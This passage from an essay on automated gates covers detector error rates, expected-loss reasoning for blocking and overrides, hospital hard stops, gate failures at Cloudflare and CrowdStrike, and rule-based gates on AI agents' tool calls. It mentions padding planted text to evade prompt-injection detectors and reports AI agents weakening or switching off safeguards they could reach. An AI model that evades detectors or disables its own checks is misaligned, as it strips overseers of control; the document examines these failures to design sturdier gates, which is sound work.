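Some gates are easy to fool. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied partly on the length of the text an agent had read, which an attacker can change. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the detector with 7.6% precision caught only 3.3% of attacks, down from 77.1%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still have hijacked an agent. A team can look for such weaknesses by regularly paying skilled people to attack its gate, but this is expensive, and a more patient attacker may still find a weakness that a week of testing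 missed.

The mix of actions also changes as agents acquire new tools and take on different work. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the tool names their detectors had learned. The same detector's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. A second detector, which reads the order of tool calls, had its rate rise from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the second detector's rate at 7% or below.

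An easier repair is to adjust the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal, which requires no labeled sessions. But when the researchers tried this on unfamiliar kinds of work, assuming a 2% attack rate, the second detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. It is safer to return the check to shadow mode and measure it again for each new tool and after any change to the model behind the check. In the meantime, though, the gate gives no protection against misuse of the new tool.

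Finally, an average can hide a group that receives most of the false blocks. Suppose the company's security testers carry out 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless actions in the invented case and receive 500 of the 999 false blocks. Their false-positive rate is then 25%, compared with 0.5% for everyone else. Snowflake saw a similar pattern when it tried its detector on staff who attack its systems to test them. The detector initially flagged activity by all of them, but it issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account.

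Separate rates for each group would reveal the problem, but each group then needs a large enough sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the $3/n$ bound also applies to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. To show that the false-positive rate is under 0.1% in each of ten groups, a team would need about 30,000 trials in total, with no false positives. Adding information about people's roles to the check, as Snowflake did, can reduce the errors, but someone who took over a security tester's account might then face less scrutiny.

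### How low is low enough?

A team can use statistics to calculate the error rate that a goal requires, but not to choose the goal. For half of the blocks in the invented case to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.09%. For nine in ten to be correct, it has to be about 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 trials without a false positive to establish. If the team instead wants no more than 5% of its 100-action tasks to include a false block, it needs a rate of about 0.05% per action, assuming independent errors.

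The choice depends on the consequences of the errors. Suppose a person can clear each false block in the invented case in one minute. Clearing all 999 then takes about 17 hours, and the gate stops 90 harmful actions. At a precision of 8%, the gate is well worth having if each of those actions would have erased a customer's records, but a waste of time if they were badly formatted commits.

Even when both kinds of error are measured in the same units, the acceptable rate varies. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studies monitors that flag doubtful steps in a language model's reasoning so the model reconsiders them. Reconsidering can fix an answer when the flag is correct but spoil it when the flag is mistaken. With one model, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve the model's accuracy overall. With another, Llama 3.1 8B, flags that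 prompted the same active rethinking had to be right at least 58.9% of the time. Google's 10% limit for code review comments is likewise a choice that suited its developers.

A requirement that measured error rates be low must state how low, and that depends on the stakes. For some grave harms, a team can't fully meet the requirement because it has no real cases to measure. If no agent at a company has ever erased the customer database, the team can measure how often a gate blocks harmless commands, but it can estimate how often the gate would block a command that erases the database only from staged attempts. If the team had to collect real cases before letting the gate block commands, the database would have to be erased several times first.

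## The cost of a wrong block, and the right to override it

A false block may delay a programmer by a minute or leave a patient without a drug for days. A team that can roughly estimate the harm from a false block, and from failing to block an unsafe action, can work out what error rate it can accept from its system.

### The expected-loss rule

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose a check has flagged an action. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is harmful, $L$ the loss that a block would avert if it is, and $B$ the cost of the block if it is not. Allowing the action has an expected loss of $pL$, and blocking it has an expected loss of $(1-p)B$. Blocking is better when

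$$(1-p)B < pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The average of $p$ over all the actions a check flags is the check's precision, so the formula gives the lowest precision at which the check should block. If a false block is as bad as the harm a correct block prevents, more than half the blocks have to be correct. If the harm is 99 times as bad, just over one in a hundred is enough. A team that insists on 95% precision is in effect treating a false block as 19 times as bad as the harm. That could make sense for a check on code layout, but hardly for a check on security holes.

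The system can also ask a person. Suppose that asking causes a loss of $A$ whatever the answer, and that the person stops a share $h$ of the harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one. The expected loss from asking is then $A + (1-h)pL$.

The table uses invented numbers, with $p = 0.05$, $B = 50$, $A = 5$ and $h = 0.5$:

| Loss averted ($L$) | Allow | Ask | Block | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
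| 50 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 47.50 | Allow |
| 400 | 20.00 | 15.00 | 47.50 | Ask |
| 10,000 | 500.00 | 255.00 | 47.50 | Block |

Only the stakes differ between rows, and in every row 19 of the check's 20 flags are wrong. With these numbers, asking is better than allowing once $L$ passes 200, and blocking is better than asking once $L$ passes 1,700.

The assumption that the person never refuses a harmless action makes asking look better than it is. If the person wrongly refused a fifth of the harmless actions, asking would cost another 9.50, and allowing would be the best response at $L = 400$. Allowing would also be the best response at that value if the person grew tired of the prompts and caught only a tenth of the harmful actions instead of half.

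### Can a check that is usually wrong still block?

The last row of the table is an objection to the third condition, which requires a gate to have low error rates. When $L$ is 10,000, blocking is better than allowing at any precision above about 0.5%, so nearly 199 in 200 blocks could be wrong. Nguyen and Tran kept a completion checker advisory, and only 2 of its 518 blocks were correct. Even that checker should block if each bad result it stopped would have done more than 258 times as much harm as a false block.

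Some doctors reason the same way. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive or manage pop-up alerts at a Boston hospital. Clinicians there wanted alerts to be more sensitive and to interrupt their work more when the danger was greater. For serious risks, they would accept false alarms and even a hard stop.

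The formula already accounts for delays that add up, even when a busy gate produces hundreds of false blocks a day. If blocking is worthwhile for one flagged action, it is worthwhile for a thousand like it, as long as each false block does the same harm. The number of false blocks weakens the case for blocking only if the total harm grows faster than that number. For example, a company might tolerate an agent that loses ten minutes a day but give up on one that can never finish a task.

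Another reply is that false alarms teach people to stop paying attention. Hospitals call this *alert fatigue*. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* failed to notice some alerts and used mental shortcuts to deal with others. The clinicians in Khan and Schnipper's paper thought that alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should be sensitive even if that meant false alarms. Yet they rarely found the existing sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and they had come to override most pop-ups, correct or not.

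Alert fatigue is a stronger argument against asking the user than against blocking. A tired doctor can click through a prompt without reading it, but can't click through a hard stop. Alert fatigue therefore lowers $h$ and may favour a block. It counts against a block if people can override the block by habit, or if false blocks make them ignore other warnings.

The last reply is that people will bypass the gate. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in medicine. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, three of the ten studies that covered users' experience found poor acceptance and workarounds. In one, doctors avoided a template for clinical notes because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers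 suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the stop's threshold. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes wards where staff switched alarms off because earlier alarms had exhausted the nurses.

A workaround that affects only one gate mostly makes that gate useless, because it lets through both harmful and harmless actions. It does more damage when it also disables other protections, as a flag that skips all verification does, or when it leaves false data in a patient's record for the next doctor to rely on.

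Habituation and bypassing both depend on how often the gate fires. Users can't get used to a gate that fires twice a year, even if it is wrong 19 times out of 20. One study in Powers and colleagues' review attributed its users' good opinion of a hard stop to how rarely they encountered it. The objection therefore holds for rare actions with grave consequences, and low precision alone does not rule out a block.

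The formula still needs an estimate of $p$, and it is easy to abuse when the harm is extreme. If $L$ is ten million and $B$ is 50, blocking is better whenever $p$ exceeds about five in a million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so almost any suspicion would seem to justify a block. A team should at least have evidence that the actions its check flags are more dangerous than those it passes. Without that evidence, the same argument would justify stopping the whole activity, and the check would serve no purpose.

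### The warfarin trial

The harm from a false block is also easy to underestimate. Patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Drug-ordering software warns about many interactions that hardly matter, but Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, that this was one of the very few shown to be important.

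At the university's main hospital, a pharmacist would phone any clinician who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept ordering them. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues published in 2010. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to either the usual phone call or a "nearly hard stop", in which the software refused the order and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic.

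Clinicians could override the stop by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The message mentioned only the phone call, and clinicians used the other route for just seven alerts. Anyone ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to discontinue the antibiotic.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the stop and 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

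The trial began in August 2006 and was due to last seven months. In February 2007 the university's ethics board ended it early because the stop had delayed treatment in four patients. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the stop would work that withholding the stop from the control group seemed unethical.

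The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Penn Medicine concluded that nobody was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay itself as a harm. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that David Bates, a doctor who wrote an editorial on the trial, judged going without the best antibiotic riskier for these patients than taking the two drugs together.

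The alerts in the group with the stop concerned only 52 patients. If all four delays were among them, the stop delayed treatment for about one patient in 13. Nobody knows how many bleeds it prevented, because the researchers had not reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs. The trial shows that a block can have serious consequences, but not that this one did more harm than good.

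The main measure doesn't settle this either. It would count a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient needed as a success, much as Google's definition of an effective false positive would count a false block on a build. It may also have counted some clinicians who complied as failures. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the group with the stop were for warfarin, and some of those clinicians may have discontinued the antibiotic first, following the message's instructions.

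### Why this is the hardest case for the three conditions

The alert appears to meet all three conditions. A computer can tell from the patient's record whether someone has ordered both drugs, and a doctor can quickly confirm it, so the alert presumably almost always detected the combination correctly. But some patients should have both drugs, and blocking the order would be wrong for them even when the detection is correct. Penn Medicine reported after the trial that about 300 of its patients a year still received the drugs together, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

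A defender of the conditions can answer that the hospital had measured the wrong error. The rate of false blocks has to include those patients, and nobody had measured that rate for this alert, so the alert did not meet the third condition. This reading seems right, but it makes the condition much harder to meet.

 

To meet it, the hospital would have had to review records and decide which patients needed both drugs. Shadow mode would have produced the list of orders to review, but it could not have shown what clinicians would do when the software blocked their orders. Strom believed clinicians were distracted halfway through an order and never called the pharmacy. Even a low rate of wrong blocks might not have been enough, because one wrong block could leave a critically ill patient without protection.

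Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops only where there is no alternative. His example was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Hardly any patient would need an exception in that case, and delaying acne treatment does little harm.

### What the reviews found

Other studies of hard stops are more favourable. Most of those in Powers and colleagues' review reported an improvement in whatever the stop was meant to change. Four compared hard stops with soft ones, which a user can dismiss by giving a reason, and three found the hard stop more effective. But none of the four compared how often the two kinds led to harm, so they provide little evidence about which is safer.

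*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds. Most of the alerts interrupted the prescriber without necessarily blocking the order. Prescribing improved in 58 of the studies, but the share was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among the others (50 of 56). Alerts about drug interactions, the kind in the warfarin trial, improved prescribing in only 5 of the 10 studies where their effect could be judged separately.

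Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. One of the other four evaluated an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose afterwards, though the researchers considered the level acceptable. This alert and the warfarin stop both changed prescribing as intended, so a change in prescribing is weak evidence that patients are better off.

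An alert that doctors can override can also help with the same problem. *Electronic medication alerts reduce inappropriate prescribing of warfarin with interacting drugs* summarises a 2006 study of such an alert. Orders for interacting drugs fell 15%, from 3,294 to 2,804 per 10,000 warfarin patients. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show how much a hard stop adds.

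### Whether anyone can undo the mistake

Reversibility affects both sides of the formula. If someone can repair the harm, a miss costs less. Suppose the full loss is $L_0$, repairing it in time costs $R$, and the chance that someone notices in time is $d$. Then

$$L = dR + (1-d)L_0$$

Suppose that permanently losing some old branches counts as a loss of 10,000, and restoring them from a backup counts as a loss of 100. If there is a 95% chance that someone notices the loss in time, $L$ falls to 595, and with the other numbers in the earlier example the system should ask instead of blocking. If the chance is only 80%, $L$ is 2,080 and blocking is best again. A backup is therefore a poor reason to relax a gate if nobody checks whether anything is missing.

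The harm from a false block depends on whether the action can wait. If a server wrongly blocks a user from deleting some branches, the user can delete them the next day and loses almost nothing. In Anthropic's auto mode, an agent can often try a safer command after a block, so a false block may require only a retry. But if a false block delays a patient's antibiotic from Monday to Thursday, the lost days of treatment can't be recovered.

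People who say that a gate should block when in doubt are usually thinking of cases like deleting a database, where the action is permanent but the block can be reversed. In the warfarin trial, neither a serious bleed nor three days without treatment could be undone, so caution did not favour either choice.

### Ways to override a block

An override reduces the cost of a false block, but people may also use it to release harmful actions. Take the earlier example with $L = 10{,}000$, and suppose that an override cuts $B$ from 50 to 10 but releases a share $o$ of the harmful actions. The expected loss is then

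$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times o \times 10{,}000 = 9.5 + 500\,o$$

Without an override it was 47.5, so the override is worth having only if it releases fewer than 7.6% of the harmful actions. If $L$ were 2,000, it could release up to 38%, so the override should be stricter when the harm is greater.

The quickest override is one where the person only has to state a reason. It suits a block with a few well-known exceptions, such as the pneumonia exception in the warfarin trial, and the reasons can help the gate's owners improve the rule. But a reason is easy to give and hard to check. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which was sensible if they did.

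A second person can judge the case independently and is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase. But this takes longer, and the warfarin trial suggests that some people will never phone. After the trial, Penn's hospitals had the pharmacist call the clinician whenever someone ordered both drugs, so the work fell to someone whose job was to do it instead of a busy doctor who had been interrupted.

Requiring a second person's approval also fails if people can bypass it too easily. Hospital wards keep many medicines in automated cabinets, and nurses can use an override to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that nurses frequently used the override when the need was not urgent. It reports causes including poor training, confusion about what the rules allow, and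 queues. One of the studies it covers suggests allowing overrides only for stated medical reasons.

A time limit keeps an exception from becoming permanent. For example, a hospital could let a doctor order the first day's doses of both drugs at once and require a pharmacist's approval for the rest. The patient would start treatment without delay, and a pharmacist would still check most of the doses. Similarly, a company could let a user's override cover one deletion instead of every deletion in the session. But people who have to renew an exception too often will start to do so without thinking.

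Finally, the system can allow the action immediately and have someone review it later. This suits emergencies in which nobody else could answer in time. Lack of time is also a reason to let a pilot overrule a flight computer. A review may deter careless overrides and reveal a faulty rule, but it cannot undo permanent harm. It also requires a reliable record and someone with time to read it.

These methods can work together. A doctor might give a reason, receive a one-day exception, and have a pharmacist review the case the next morning. When an action can't be undone but can safely wait, such as erasing a customer database, it is better to require a second person's approval beforehand.

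### What override rates reveal and hide

If people override a rule nearly every time, something is probably wrong with it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how high override rates were used to find faulty alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. An alert counted as overridden if the person who saw it took no action. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides from January to June 2023.

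One alert reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the list of these medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alert, for suicide risk, relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else.

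Overrides of a third alert, which checked whether a patient was under the right isolation precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. The technical staff found no errors in its logic or changes to its code, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. A rule can become wrong even if its code doesn't change, and a rise in overrides may be the first sign.

However, a high override rate doesn't prove that a rule is bad. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a known exception or a justified clinical decision as easily as fatigue. In *A maximum surgical blood ordering schedule*, a hospital's software issued alerts about blood tests that were unnecessary under its guidelines before certain operations. In the first three months, doctors overrode 37% of 6,240 alerts for reasons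 the hospital accepted, such as anaemia, but the rule was still useful because they cancelled the test in 11%.

Override rates, like error rates, can differ greatly between groups. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down the drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts overall, but 96% in emergency care and only 48% in family and internal medicine.

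A low override rate is harder to interpret, since it may mean that the rule is right or that the override is too much trouble. It also leaves out people who avoid the gate, such as the doctors who stopped using the template with hard stops. At the hospital Khan and Schnipper studied, the staff who maintain alerts review those that clinicians accept 1% of the time or less, and retire at most two a month out of thousands. A stop that most doctors obey would never come up for review, even if it occasionally kept a patient from a necessary drug. Researchers found the four delays in Philadelphia because they were checking each month for patients who had gone without treatment.

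## When the gate itself fails

The three conditions describe a check's verdicts: whether facts settle them, how easily someone can confirm them, and how often they are wrong. They presuppose that the check ran, that it had the right data, and that whoever it restrains could not alter it. A team that carefully measured a gate's error rates in March may still have no guarantee that any of this is true on a given day in July.

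### A gate that passed without checking

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate in the release process for software that ran detectors over stored sensor readings. Before each release, the gate ran test cases to check whether the detectors behaved as expected. On one run, it passed the release after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of the two test cases for false alarms and only six of the eight for consistency.

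One of the databases that the cases read was not ready. Each case that needed it raised an error, and the gate recorded that case as unavailable. The gate then looked for violations only among the cases that had produced a result, and it passed the release if it found none. It would therefore pass a release even if no case had produced a result.

This lasted for about two weeks. Anyone counting false blocks during that time would have found none. The only outward sign was that the run was short, because much of the work was missing. There was no obvious bug either. The setup step reported the missing database as a warning and carried on, and the records correctly showed no result for the cases.

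The repair added a second requirement:

$$\text{pass} \iff |V| = 0 \;\text{ and }\; |R| = |E|$$

Along with its verdict, the gate now reports how many cases it ran. It calculates the expected number, $E$, from the case definitions, so adding a case raises $E$. If some cases didn't run, the verdict is "unable to determine", which blocks the release. Under this rule, the next build failed immediately, on the same six cases out of eight, and builds passed again only after the team got all eight to run. Jeon also recommends testing every such gate with an input in which nothing runs, because tests that always produce results will never reveal the fault.

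The count shows how much the gate examined, but not how well. Even after the repair, the gate did not check whether each detector detected what it should. Separate work found one detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would still have passed if that detector had stopped firing.

Jeon found the same mistake in the repository that held the paper, which had a check meant to keep identifying terms out. The check passed if it had read no files. It read only new changes, so it could not find a list of such terms in an earlier version that was already published. In one copy of the repository, it had never run automatically because nobody had applied the setting that points the version-control program to it. Jeon had assumed the check was working because its file was there.

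Jeon anonymised the original system, so readers can't inspect it. Jeon also collected the cases while looking for this pattern, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is. But the argument about the empty set doesn't depend on the case study. Any team can test its own gate by disconnecting the database and seeing whether the gate still passes.

### Running on the wrong data

A check can also run every time and apply an exact rule correctly, but still fail because its information is wrong. One of Jeon's public examples comes from vLLM, a program for running language models. It counts the free slots in one of its memory stores and admits a request if there is room. Because of a bug, the program added 1,500 slots to the count at every step, even though no slots had become free. In Jeon's test, the count reached 15,692 in a store with 8,192 slots, and the program then approved a request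 too large for the whole store. Comparing the count with the store's capacity would have exposed the error at the second step.

A much larger failure of this kind happened at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Its bot check scores each request according to whether a person or a program seems to have sent it, and website owners can block requests based on the score. The check relies on a data file that Cloudflare replaces every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new version exceeded the software's limit of 200.

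The results depended on which version of Cloudflare's software handled the traffic. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many real people. This failure was in one respect worse, because the zeros looked like valid scores. A gate should therefore test its data before relying on it, for instance by checking the file's size and age, and give no verdict if the data is implausible.

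### Fail open or fail closed

A gate *fails open* if it allows an action when its check cannot run, and *fails closed* if it stops the action. Often nobody deliberately chooses between the two. Jeon's gate failed open because of the way it counted, and Cloudflare's newer software in effect failed closed because a programmer had assumed that the file would always load.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes gates that fail open. The gates are short programs that check an airline agent's proposed booking changes against the airline's rules. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and allows the change, so that bugs in the gates don't cause new false blocks. A crash is only weak evidence that the change breaks a rule, and without the gates the agent would have made the change anyway.

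A practitioner's post, *Putting an AI Reviewer in the Merge Gate*, recommends the opposite choice, which is to mark the code as unreviewed and alert a person when an AI reviewer cannot run. Otherwise any fault that stops the reviewer would let unreviewed code through. Rhodes's procedure for checking agents' rules takes a third approach and sends the question to a judge when the fixed check crashes. This avoids a blanket choice, but the judge is slower and makes its own mistakes, and an outage may send it far more cases than it can handle.

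The expected-loss rule can help to choose between open and closed. A check that is down flags nothing, so the chance that an action is harmful is the base rate $\pi$ instead of the check's precision. With $L$ again as the loss averted and $B$ as the cost of a false block, failing closed is better when

$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,B$$

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and $B$ is 50. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if $L$ exceeds 49,950, whereas blocking a flagged action with a 5% chance of being harmful is worthwhile once $L$ exceeds 950. So even when blocking flagged actions is justified, it may still be better for the gate to fail open.

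An attacker who can crash the gate on purpose can change this result. If one in ten of the actions that arrive during a crash is harmful, the threshold falls to 450. The length of the outage can also change the result, since a gate that fails closed stops everyone at once. A five-minute wait may not harm a customer at all, but a company that has to wait all day could lose its customers.

When nobody has good numbers, the choice can rest on the stakes and whether the damage can be repaired. A gate should fail closed if a harmful action would do grave and permanent damage and harmless actions can wait, as with a command to erase a customer database. A gate should fail open if people can repair or tolerate what gets through and a stoppage would do more damage. Cloudflare's bot check should fail open because a website can tolerate an hour of extra bots more easily than an hour without visitors.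 If wrongly allowing an action and wrongly blocking it could both do permanent damage, as with the warfarin order, neither default is safe and the hospital needs a person ready to take over.

If new data is unreadable, Cloudflare's system now continues with the last version that worked, which the company calls failing stale. If that version is unavailable, the system fails open or closed depending on the kind of failure, and the bot check would fail open. Old data suits some checks better than others. Last week's list of bots is still mostly right, but an employee list of the same age might let in someone dismissed yesterday.

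A gate that fails closed also needs an override that still works when the gate is down. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage can lock out the engineers who need to repair it. The company has built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. A gate that fails open needs an alarm and a count of the actions it let through unexamined. Any harmful actions among them are misses, and leaving them out makes the measured miss rate too low.

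### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Falcon can stop malicious programs on a customer's computer. Part of it runs in the operating system's kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

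CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules as data files, without changing the program. A gate called the Content Validator checks each file before release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in the number of inputs for one type of rule. The written definition listed 21, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator relied on the definition, so it accepted rules that used the 21st input.

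For months this had no effect. Every earlier rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position, which matches anything, so the program never read that input. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases whose rules had the same wildcard. One of the rules released on 19 July was the first to require a particular value there. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed.

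The validator seems to satisfy much of what the three conditions require. A program can count inputs exactly, and the check is quick to run and easy to confirm. It also had a good record. CrowdStrike released the rules based on its testing in March, its trust in the validator, and earlier successful releases, according to the company's preliminary report, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This record came from rules unlike the new one, so the third condition was not met, but that was much harder to see beforehand because nobody had thought of the 21st input as something that made a rule different.

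CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. It changed the validator and added tests that require a particular value in every position. It also decided to test each new rule in the part of the program that would use it, which the validator had not done. These repairs all address this fault or ones close to it.

### Staged release and rollback

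CrowdStrike's other main change would also help against faults nobody has anticipated. New rules now go first to a small group of computers and then to successively larger groups. After each step, the company watches for crashes or a jump in false alarms and withdraws the rule if something is wrong. In its *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, CrowdStrike reports that this process is in place and that customers have some control over when they receive updates.

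If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected computers first and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Even a few dozen machines would probably have revealed this fault, since it crashed computers soon after they received the file. Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first group. By the $3/n$ bound, CrowdStrike would have to watch about 30,000 computers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000.

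Staged release and rollback should therefore be conditions for any system that can block actions, alongside the three that concern its verdicts. Measured error rates describe only the version of a check that was tested. Each new rule or data file changes the check slightly, and a gate's owners may make several such changes a day. They can't repeat a full trial each time, but they can limit how many people a bad change reaches and how long it lasts. Rollback also has to work after the failure, because a computer that keeps crashing may not run long enough to receive a corrected file.

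A staged release protects only against changes that go through it. In June 2025 a Google system that checks requests against usage policies crashed around the world. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released the faulty code region by region, but the code did nothing until a certain kind of policy appeared. When someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds. Google also said it would make this check fail open, according to a report reproduced on Ventrata's status page.

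Staging takes time, which is the usual objection to it. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both distribute new data quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and customers who receive an update last remain exposed for longer. This is a good reason to keep the stages short, perhaps minutes for an urgent rule, but a weaker reason to skip them, given the outages at both companies. Cloudflare (2025) reports that less than three weeks after the bot-check outage, another outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if the network's health declines.

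Staging also catches some errors better than others. Crashes are obvious, and people complain about false blocks, but a gate that has silently stopped checking causes no crashes or complaints, so it would pass every stage. Each stage should therefore include simulated harmful actions that the gate ought to block, as well as Jeon's count of what the gate examined.

### Keeping the gate out of reach

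The last assumption is that the party a gate restrains can't change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened or switched off safeguards they could reach (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The restrained party must therefore be unable to edit the gate, whatever its motives, because a check that an agent disables by accident while tidying up is as useless as one it disables on purpose.

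The gate's settings, alarms and logs need the same protection as its code. So does the list of cases the gate should run, because if an agent can shorten that list, comparing $R$ with $E$ no longer reveals anything. The facts the gate relies on should come from fields the agent cannot write. If the gate fails open, the agent must also be unable to crash it.

Coding agents pose a difficulty here, because a company may want them to maintain its checks along with the rest of its software. The company can let an agent propose a change to a gate but keep the existing version in force until a person who did not ask for the change approves it. That person should first see the edited gate run on actions it ought to block, since an edit can look like routine maintenance and still make the gate allow everything.

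## Blocking the actions of AI agents

Even if an agent can't alter its gate, the gate still has to block the right actions. An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a command or change a record in another program. The gate checks each call before it runs. Some gates are short programs that apply fixed rules, and others are language models that read the call and judge whether to allow it.

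### Fixed rules for an airline's agent

In the benchmark τ²-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings. The agent has a written policy to follow, but its tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it. When Reddy and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the agent, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

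They added gates of the form

$$g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

A gate reads the proposed call and the current bookings, but it calls no model and changes nothing. If it rejects the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The main experiment used four gates, and a separate audit counted how many of each gate's blocks were correct:

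| Gate | What it blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that is ineligible because of its fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 of 161 |
| Read first | Changing a record that the agent has not read in this session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 2 of 42 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

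The agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times. With the gates, its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was nearly the same in a repeat with three times as many attempts. Of the 31 extra successes, 25 came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, success fell only without the cancellation gate. The drop was just 2 points, which is small compared with the total gain and could be chance. The count of correct blocks is better evidence, since the cancellation gate made about two thirds of those in the table.

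The baggage gate shows that an exact rule can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third, even when the rule is only a few lines long. The gate reads facts from the database and runs instantly, and anyone can repeat its calculation. But 40 of its 42 blocks stopped a change that the benchmark's own solution makes.

The cancellation gate's perfect record may also overstate its reliability. The audit counts a block as correct if the benchmark's solution avoids the same call, so blocking a harmless but unnecessary call would count as a success. The 161 blocks came from repeated attempts at the same tasks, and the team had written its gates for the policy those tasks test. A trial on new tasks would be more convincing.

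A fixed rule has a clear advantage when someone lies to the agent. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, while those without them did so in at most 1 of 16. The gate used the airline's records, which the customer could not change.

An agent may not find a good action after a bad one is blocked. In another task, the agent repeatedly received the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where tools already enforce the rules, as in the benchmark's retail tasks. Successes there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 after the team added gates, largely because a bug blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted.

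### How much a fixed rule can cover

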